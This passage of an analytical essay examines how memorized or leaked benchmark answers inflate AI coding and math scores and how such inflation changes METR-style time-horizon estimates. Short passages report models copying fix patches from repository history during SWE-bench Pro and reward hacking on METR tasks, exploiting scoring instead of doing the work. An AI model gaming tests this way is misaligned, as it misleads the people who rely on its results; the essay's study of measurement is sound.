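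Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the accepted one and estimate the probability that the model being tested had copied from memory. Claude looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, or comments with the same distinctive wording, and was instructed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second, rule-based check looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models compared, Anthropic removed the task for all of them and recalculated the scores.

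At a threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of each test and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the smallest lead that could remain, which is each lead minus 3.5 points.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Smallest lead after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
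| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |

Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, which is convincing for most of the lead. The result is weaker evidence of how much each score is inflated. Mythos Preview did about equally well with and without the suspect tasks, whereas Opus 4.6 did worse when they were included. The suspect tasks therefore seem to be harder, and Anthropic says that Mythos Preview may have memorized some that the older models couldn't solve. If, without memorization, including these tasks would have lowered Mythos Preview's score as much as it lowered Opus 4.6's, then memorization raised Mythos Preview's score by up to about 3.5 points.

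That estimate is too low if Opus 4.6 had also memorized some of the patches. In the extreme case, where a model solved every suspect task but could have solved none of them without memorization, its score would be inflated by 8 to 15 points. The auditor can also miss a remembered method written in different words, just as text filters miss rephrased contest problems. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect but gives no error rates.

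Outside doubts about the Pro score remain. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis, puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the trend on that test, a larger lead than on most other tests. It mentions memorization as a possible reason.

Anthropic used a stronger method for CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. It found most of the question-and-answer pairs in its training data, then altered 100 items so that their answers changed. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all did better on the altered items than on the originals, so having the answers in its training data apparently helped Mythos Preview little. Anthropic reports no such experiment with software tasks. Its card for Claude Opus 5 also gives no scores with suspect SWE-bench tasks removed. That card describes SWE-bench Pro as having "reduced" leakage, whereas the Mythos card claimed there was none.

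### Recent issues and newly written tasks

Programmers report new issues every day, so testers can compare a model's scores on issues from before and after its training cutoff, as with programming contests. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live draw on recent GitHub issues for this purpose. Issues are harder to match by difficulty than contest problems, because they range from one-line corrections to changes across many files, and no human ratings put them on one scale.

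Another way is to write new tasks. DeepSWE has 113 long software tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to avoid contamination. The table compares the scores Anthropic reported on DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 69.7% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.2% | 68.8% | −10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 59.0% | −10.2 |
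| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 72.7% | +8.1 |

The three Claude models each scored about 10 points lower on DeepSWE than on Pro, which could just mean that DeepSWE is harder. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is almost the same on both tests, 10.0 points on Pro and 9.8 on DeepSWE, so leaked Pro tasks probably don't explain the improvement. OpenAI argued in February that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected real improvement in software skill, but these results suggest that some recent gains on older public tasks do carry over to new ones.

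The order of the companies is harder to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol is 14.6 points behind Opus 5 on Pro but 3.9 points ahead on DeepSWE. DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, so a 3.9-point lead could easily be chance, but the 18.5-point change in the gap between the models is nearly three times its standard error of about 6.5. This could be because Claude had more exposure to Pro's patches in training, or because it is better at guessing what the tests for Pro's broken tasks require. The setups may also have differed, since Anthropic took other companies' scores from those companies or from public leaderboards. Running all four models with the same tools on both tests would rule out a difference in setup.

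### METR's private tasks

Time-horizon comparisons often use METR's own software tasks, rather than SWE-bench, to measure agentic performance. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, drawn from RE-Bench, HCAST and a set of shorter new tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

At least some of these tasks are private. To test an open model on them, METR has to find a company that will run the model without storing any of the data it receives, as METR requires. Otherwise the company could keep a copy of each task, and the copy might end up in someone's training data. This risk matters less for contest problems, which are normally public within days.

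A model is less likely to memorize a private task than a public bug fix in Django. But METR's page on time horizons doesn't specify which tasks or solutions are public, and it doesn't report any search for them in training data or any comparison of public and private tasks. The case for low contamination therefore rests on how METR handles its tasks rather than on a measurement of contamination.

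METR's tasks should also be less likely to have tests that reject correct work. METR paid skilled people to attempt most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models, and used the successful attempts to estimate how long those tasks take. If a test had a hidden requirement that every competent solution failed, METR would have seen that nobody could finish the task.

The suite's main weakness is in measuring long time horizons, and METR regards those above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models' results depend mostly on the longest tasks, so a few leaked solutions to those tasks could affect the results more than the same number of leaks on an AIME paper that the models nearly always get right.

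### Answers found during the test

In an agentic test, unlike a contest test without tools, a model may also find the solution while it works if it can search the web or look through files. Its score can then be too high even if its training data was uncontaminated.

A software project normally keeps a record of its past changes. If the copy given to the model includes changes made after the issue was reported, the model can read the patch that fixed it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from these records. Memorization, copying during the evaluation, or lax tests can inflate a Pro score, and a tester has to examine the model's steps as well as its patch to tell which.

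On web-search tests, developers block pages known to contain the answers and check what the model read. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 leaked solutions in one setup of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When it blocked the sources and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score too much, since the model could find most of them without the leaked solutions.

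#### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol estimates

A model can also pass an agentic task by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR calls this reward hacking, and uses language models, keyword searches and human reviewers to find suspicious runs, changing their scores where necessary.

How evaluators score runs in which a model cheated can affect the result more than any leak described so far. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted those runs. The two higher figures are far beyond 16 hours, the longest time horizon that METR trusts its tasks to measure.

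Contamination doesn't cause this spread, and using new tasks wouldn't narrow it, because a model can exploit the scoring of a task that nobody has published. Leaving out cheated runs or counting them as failures doesn't give a definitive score either, because the model might have completed some of those tasks honestly, as happened with the eight BrowseComp questions.

### How agentic and contest scores compare

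SWE-bench Verified is probably about as exposed as an old AIME exam. Its issues and patches are public and predate the training cutoffs of current models, and widely used software contains copies of the patches. A full patch is harder to memorize than a three-digit answer, but on the faulty tasks a model may only need to remember a single name, such as `get_annotation`.

OpenAI's questioning of the models suggests that SWE-bench Pro is less affected by memorization, but some models copied its answers during the test. DeepSWE and METR's private tasks are the least exposed of the agentic tests discussed here. New contest problems are just as clean until they spread online, but testers can keep private tasks out of circulation for longer.

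There is firm evidence that models have seen some of SWE-bench Verified, but the evidence on how many points this adds to their scores is much weaker than for the AIME, where MathArena found large gaps between scores on old and new papers. The closest equivalent for software is the reduction of up to 3.5 points in Mythos Preview's lead. That figure comes from the model's own developer and measures the difference between two models that may both have memorized patches.

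Correcting an agentic score for leaks would lower it, while correcting for overly strict tests would raise it. Nobody has measured both effects on the same model for SWE-bench Verified and Pro, so even the direction of the combined correction is uncertain. A reader who lowers an old AIME score by 15 points therefore has no good reason to assume that the SWE-bench score beside it is accurate, or that it is too high by a similar amount.

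## Converting inflated scores into time horizons

Converting scores into METR's 50% time horizons shows how much of short-answer tests' lead would disappear if the scores were corrected for leaked problems. The conversion depends on how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

### The horizon equation

METR works with the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It assumes that they fall by the same amount each time the human time for a task doubles:

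log-odds of success = β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. If *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. When METR knows only a model's total score, it sets β to about 0.6, the average on its own software tasks. Each doubling of task length then divides the odds of success by 1.8. (In a March 2026 analysis, METR writes the equation with natural logarithms, which turns the same slope into 0.87.)

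Suppose every problem in a test takes a skilled person 30 minutes and a model solves 90% of them. The log-odds of success are ln 9, or 2.20. Dividing by 0.6, the change in log-odds per doubling of task length, gives 3.66 doublings, so the horizon is 30 × 2^3.66, or about 380 minutes. If the model would have solved only 80% without leaks, the horizon is about 150 minutes. The correction divides the horizon by about 2.6, whatever the task length.

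The table gives this factor for several corrections. The months column shows how much earlier a leading model would have reached the corrected horizon, assuming that horizons double every four months. That is close to the doubling time of 131 days that METR (2026) measured on its software tasks for models released since 2023.

| Reported and corrected score | Horizon divided by (slope 0.6) | In months | Horizon divided by (slope 1.4) |
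|---|---|---|---|
| 90% → 80% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 90% → 70% | 4.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% → 50% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 97% → 95% | 1.8 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

A ten-point correction matters more near the top of the scale because lowering a score from 90% to 80% doubles the number of failures, while lowering it from 60% to 50% increases failures by only a quarter.

A steeper slope shrinks every factor, because when success falls quickly with task length, a given change in the score implies a smaller change in the horizon. A slope of 1.4 is realistic for programming contests. METR notes that hard LiveCodeBench problems would have to take 40 times as long as easy ones for the test's slope to match that of its software tasks, but it estimates that they take only five times as long. That implies a slope of about 0.6 × log₂ 40 / log₂ 5, or 1.4.

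The size of the correction also depends on the shape of the curve. If a model has a constant chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and correcting its score from 90% to 80% divides the horizon by 2.1 instead of 2.6.

### Exams with short and long problems

Real exams mix easy and hard problems. To estimate how long each question takes on a mock AIME, a practice paper in the format of the real exam, METR assumed that test-takers divide the 180 minutes among the 15 questions so that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. On that assumption, the first question would take about 5 minutes and the last about 24.

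METR then allowed for human failures. It estimated that a student who would score about 10 out of 15 solves the first question 98% of the time and the last one 10% of the time. A task's length is the total time such people would spend on it until one succeeds, so the last question counts as about 24 minutes divided by 0.10, or 240 minutes.

If the success rates in between fall evenly on the log-odds scale, then at a slope of 0.6, a score of 90% on this paper gives a horizon of 7.4 hours and a score of 80% gives 2.5 hours. Correcting a score from 90% to 80% divides the horizon by 3.0 rather than 2.6, and correcting it from 90% to 70% divides it by 6.5 rather than 4.8. The factors are larger because a model that scores 90% solves nearly all the short problems and would still do so with a somewhat shorter horizon. Most of the drop in score has to come from the few long problems, so the horizon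 has to fall further to lower the total by ten points.

Using a faster human baseline can shorten the horizon as much as subtracting ten points for leaks. If METR had used top contestants who solve every question in the same 180 minutes, the last question would count as 24 minutes instead of 240, and a score of 90% would give a horizon of 2.4 hours. METR says that its task lengths would be shorter for top scorers, and that it chose a weaker student to match the people who produced its other human times.

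### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, is the main source for the claim that models are further ahead on some kinds of tests than on others. METR used existing results rather than running new experiments, and chose nine tests that had public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people.

When separate scores were available for easy, medium and hard problems, METR found the horizon and slope that best fit each model's results. When there was only a total score, it fixed the slope at 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. It left a test out of the main comparison if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, because the time humans need for a problem then predicts its difficulty for a model too poorly. To check the fixed-slope method, METR applied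 it to its own software tasks. The horizons were usually within 25% of those from the full method, and always within a factor of two.

Horizons on contest mathematics, science questions, programming problems and METR's software tasks were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes. The horizon on the software tasks was about 100 minutes, so horizons on the contests were at most about twice as long, and those on some short-answer tests were shorter. Horizons on two tests of computer use, OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those on the other tests.

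A rough calculation supports the figure for OSWorld, where a model operates a computer through its screen. Ho (2025) reports in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that people take a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeed about 73% of the time, while the best AI system scored 42.5%. Dividing the time by the human success rate, as METR does, gives about 155 seconds. A score of 42.5% puts the horizon half a doubling below that, at just under two minutes, or about one fifty-fifth of the 100-minute horizon on METR's software tasks.

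The lead is therefore 40-fold or more over computer use but between nothing and twofold over METR's software tasks, although both involve many steps with tools. The OSWorld paper reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of a sample of failures. Poor clicking could explain a large part of the larger lead over computer use without any leaked contest problems, though METR notes that it may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can interact with a page through its text.

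*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on METR's metric, questions whether different kinds of difficulty can be expressed in a common unit of time. METR's check of the slopes partly addresses this concern, since it keeps only tests where longer tasks are harder for models. But a good fit within mathematics and within software doesn't show that an hour represents the same difficulty in both.

### How clean the contest scores were

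METR used three sets of contest-like problems, and they differ in how likely the models were to have seen them.

LiveCodeBench is the least exposed to contamination. METR used the version with problems from 1 November 2024 to 1 May 2025, all published after the May 2024 training cutoff that Zheng and colleagues list for o4-mini, one of the models in the comparison. Models with a January 2025 cutoff, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, could have been trained on problems from the first months of that period.

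*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) looked for leaks in LiveCodeBench scores on problems from May 2023 to April 2025, a period that includes nearly all of METR's. It compared each model's scores before and after its cutoff, then subtracted the change for two models whose 2025 cutoffs fall outside the test period. Any drop in those two models' scores reflects harder contests rather than leaks. The study reports no detectable leak, but one of the test's assumptions failed a check, and the study doesn't base its claims about code on this result. The result is mild evidence that leaks contributed little.

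The human times for LiveCodeBench are much less reliable than the dates. A METR researcher used his own approximate times from preparing for job interviews, which were 8 minutes for an easy LeetCode problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. If he was twice as fast as a typical professional, the true horizon is twice as long, an error as large as the LiveCodeBench horizon's lead over the horizon on METR's software tasks.

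The mock AIME scores come from Epoch AI, a research group that tests models under standard conditions. Online copies of the mock paper could leak its problems, as could copies of the real AIME if the mock paper reuses problems from it. METR doesn't give the mock paper's date, so readers can't compare it with the models' training cutoffs. The typical gap on the real AIME 2024, 10 to 20 points, is a plausible upper range for the correction, but it wasn't measured on this test.

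MATH is the most exposed to leaks of the three, because its problems were public long before almost all of the models in the comparison were released. METR took the scores from a public leaderboard that gives only totals, so it had to assume the slope. The human times come from one METR researcher, who answered 24 of 28 training problems correctly. A horizon from MATH needs the largest correction for leaks, but nobody has measured the size of that correction for the leading models.

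LiveCodeBench and the two mathematics tests still gave horizons in the same broad range. If leaks had produced most of the length of these horizons, the test with the newest problems should have given a much shorter one. Inflation by a factor of two could go unnoticed in a range this wide, but not inflation by a factor of 40.

### Correcting the contest side

Suppose a model scores 90% on a contest and its time horizon on contest problems is 40 times as long as on computer use. With a slope of 0.6, leaks would explain the whole lead only if the true contest score were about 27%. For a 100-fold lead at the same slope, the true score would have to be about 14%. With the AIME's mix of short and long problems, a true score of about 40% would be enough to eliminate a 40-fold lead.

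Those are corrections of 50 to 76 points, far larger than the usual gap on AIME 2024. Subtracting 20 points from 90% reduces a 40-fold lead to about eightfold for problems of equal length, or sixfold for the AIME's mix of problems. Even a correction of 40 points, as large as QwQ-32B-Preview's unusually large gap, would leave a lead of about threefold for problems of equal length.

A small score correction can erase the smaller lead over METR's software tasks. A twofold lead disappears if a score of 90% should have been 83%, a difference of two AIME problems out of 30. A 10-point correction erases any lead up to 2.6-fold, or up to threefold with the AIME's mix of problems.

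At the steeper slope of 1.4, a 10-point correction erases at most a 1.5-fold lead. The true score would have to be below 1% to erase a 40-fold lead. METR's choice of slope therefore affects the answer about as much as the number of points subtracted.

### Correcting both sides

Agentic scores can be inflated too. Suppose that correcting for inflation lowers the contest score from 90% to 80% and the agentic score from 70% to 60%. The contest horizon shrinks by a factor of 2.6 and the agentic horizon by 1.7, so the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of only 1.5, for example from 40 to 26.

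If the agentic test rejects correct work, its score should instead go up. Raising it from 70% to 80% makes the agentic horizon 1.9 times as long. Combined with the 10-point correction to the contest score, this divides the lead by 4.8. For SWE-bench, either calculation could be closer to the truth.

METR has partly measured how contamination affects time horizons on its own tasks. About 15% of the current suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, which involve AI research. The public copies carry a request not to train on them. METR's March analysis recalculated each model's horizon without the public tasks. For most models, the horizon changed by 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, a factor of 1.7.

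Other evidence suggests that chance caused this drop, although a leak could produce the same pattern. Nearly all of the improvement over Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from four RE-Bench tasks. These are optimization tasks, which Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR concludes that a handful of tasks can change a time horizon substantially.

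Even if the whole drop were inflation, it would be no larger than the effect of correcting a score from 70% to 60%, and it is within METR's normal uncertainty. METR (2026) says that its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with error bars from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

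The older version of the suite had even fewer tasks in the range that mattered for the 2025 comparison. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours. A twofold difference between contests and software in the 2025 comparison could come from leaked problems, the small sample of 14 tasks, or errors in one researcher's memory of his LeetCode practice.

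### Why a near-perfect score no longer gives a horizon

As a score approaches 100%, small corrections to it produce large changes in the horizon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains this for tasks with many independent steps. If each step fails with a small probability ε, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% therefore doubles the horizon from about 69 steps to 138.

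The same thing happens with a total score. On 30 problems of equal length, with a slope of 0.6, a model that solves 29 has a horizon 2.3 times as long as one that solves 28. This difference is equivalent to about five months of progress, and a single leaked answer, lucky guess or marking error can produce it. If a model solves all 30, the equation gives no finite horizon.

GPT-5.5 scored 97% on AIME 2026. With METR's human times for the mock AIME, that score would imply a time horizon of about 36 hours, while a score of 95% would imply 19 hours. But the hardest question on the exam counts as only about four hours of human work, so the exam can't show whether the model succeeds on longer problems.

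The slope also becomes unreliable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, METR found that the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones, so it could no longer measure their horizons reliably. The few remaining failures may come from faulty questions rather than difficult ones.

Agentic tests are reaching the same limit. In its March analysis, METR counted Claude Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's success rate had gone up, because the fitted curve became steeper. Horizon estimates from contests are at least as fragile near the top of the scale, since a few careless errors on easy problems can flatten the curve and lengthen the estimate.

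### Estimates from 2026

METR's page of current measurements still refers to the 2025 study for other domains. Several 2026 studies give newer estimates for individual domains, and together they allow a rough update.

#### Newer mathematics problems

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) uses MathArena's results on 50 puzzles published between May 2025 and April 2026, for models that could run code. For human times, it uses the five fastest on each puzzle, because slower times may include hours before the person started. The table compares the paper's time horizons, in hours, under different human baselines.

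| Model | Fastest solver | Five fastest | 20 fastest | 50 fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 17.9 | 107 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.7 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 44.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. Its horizon on these puzzles is about a quarter as long if the human times come from the five fastest people, but three times as long if they come from the 50 fastest, so the choice of people determines whether the model is ahead on contests. METR timed skilled professionals, who are probably slower than the five fastest members of a worldwide puzzle site, so the first comparison understates the puzzle horizon relative to the software one. The second overstates it if the slower times include delays.

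The result also depends on the level of reliability. At an 80% chance of success, Holmes and Schmitt put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on the puzzles at 1.27 hours, almost the same as the roughly 1.2 hours that METR's figures imply for its software tasks. The model's success rate falls more steeply with task length on the puzzles (a slope of about 1.0) than on the software tasks, and the two curves converge at shorter tasks.

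Most of the puzzles came out before these models, so the answers could have leaked, although the site forbids publishing them. If they did, the true horizons on the puzzles are even shorter. Some of the fastest people may have used AI, which would make the puzzles look quicker to solve than they are, and the horizons look shorter than they are.

The slopes for the three models, calculated from the ratio of their 50% and 80% horizons, are between about 0.8 and 1.4. At those slopes, correcting a score from 90% to 80% divides the horizon by 1.5 to 2.0. The way a model is run can change its horizon more than that. In the same data, GPT-5's horizon was 0.56 hours on its own and 1.44 hours inside a program that broke up the problem and let it retry. That is a factor of 2.6, though the two versions didn't face exactly the same puzzles.

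#### Newer computer-use tasks

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 long computer tasks, and two annotators estimated how long each would take a person. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, 16.7% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and none of those above 163 minutes. It did not reach 50% in any length range, so any 50% time horizon would be shorter than most of the tasks.

If a typical task in the shortest group takes 20 minutes, the usual slope of 0.6 puts GPT-5.5's horizon on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 5 minutes. Using the group around 110 minutes instead gives about 17 minutes. GPT-5.4's horizon of 4.3 hours on Project Euler is 15 to 50 times as long, and the gap would probably be wider if the same model were compared on both, since GPT-5.5 is newer. The long lead of mathematics over computer use thus seems to have continued into 2026, on problems much less exposed than those in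 MATH. Some of that lead may reflect strict marking, because OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as complete only if the model meets every checkpoint.

#### Putting more kinds of work on one scale

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to avoid guessing how long tasks take humans. They estimate the difficulty of each task from which models pass it, then use METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into minutes. This places software repair, machine-learning competitions, office work and security challenges on one scale. They find that horizons double about every six months. They also criticize METR's comparison across domains for needing a separate rule of thumb for each test.

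If solutions have leaked and many models solve a task from memory, the study's method treats the task as easy and assigns it a short human time. The leak then lowers the task's estimated length instead of raising the measured horizon. The study also includes no mathematics contests, so it doesn't measure their lead.

A horizon may not be a useful measure for some kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI responses to more than 12,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people lowered the log-odds of an acceptable response by only 0.27, or 0.08 per doubling. At that slope, correcting a score from 70% to 60% would divide the horizon by more than 40. METR's rule would exclude such data, and it should, because such a small shift in workers' opinions can't represent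 a 40-fold change in ability.

### What to subtract from the lead

The case that the lead is mostly an artefact is strongest when the comparison is with METR's software tasks. Seven points of inflation would explain that entire lead, and the typical gap on AIME 2024 is larger than that. Errors in the rough human times could also produce a lead of that size without any leak. On the newer Project Euler puzzles, the lead reverses if the human times are taken from the fastest people.

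Leaked answers can't explain why time horizons are so much longer for contests than for computer use. Leaks would have to account for most of the contest score, but o3-mini scored 86.7% on AIME 2025, which it can't have seen. No plausible correction to a score that high would reduce the horizon to the two minutes that METR's method gives for OSWorld. If the gap is an artefact, it must have another cause, such as human completion times that are far too long for contests or far too short for computer use.

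A third position is that contest scores should also be adjusted for practice, because few other kinds of work have so much training material. On this view, even a time horizon from a fresh AIME is weak evidence of how well a model handles other reasoning that takes people just as long.

The training experiment in *Seirênes* gives a rough size for this adjustment. Assuming a slope of 0.6 and equal task lengths, the small model's rise from 56.8% to 70.8% on AIME 2026 doubles its horizon without any leaked problems. The full effect of practice is probably larger, since the model had already trained on mathematics before the experiment.

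That doubling belongs in the horizon when the goal is to forecast how the model will do on next year's contest. It is misleading as evidence that models reason better in mathematics than in software, because models have had different amounts of practice in the two fields. But removing practice from the contest scores alone would be unfair, because software scores include practice too. A fair comparison would need models trained on equal amounts of both, or new types of problems in each field for which no training collections exist.
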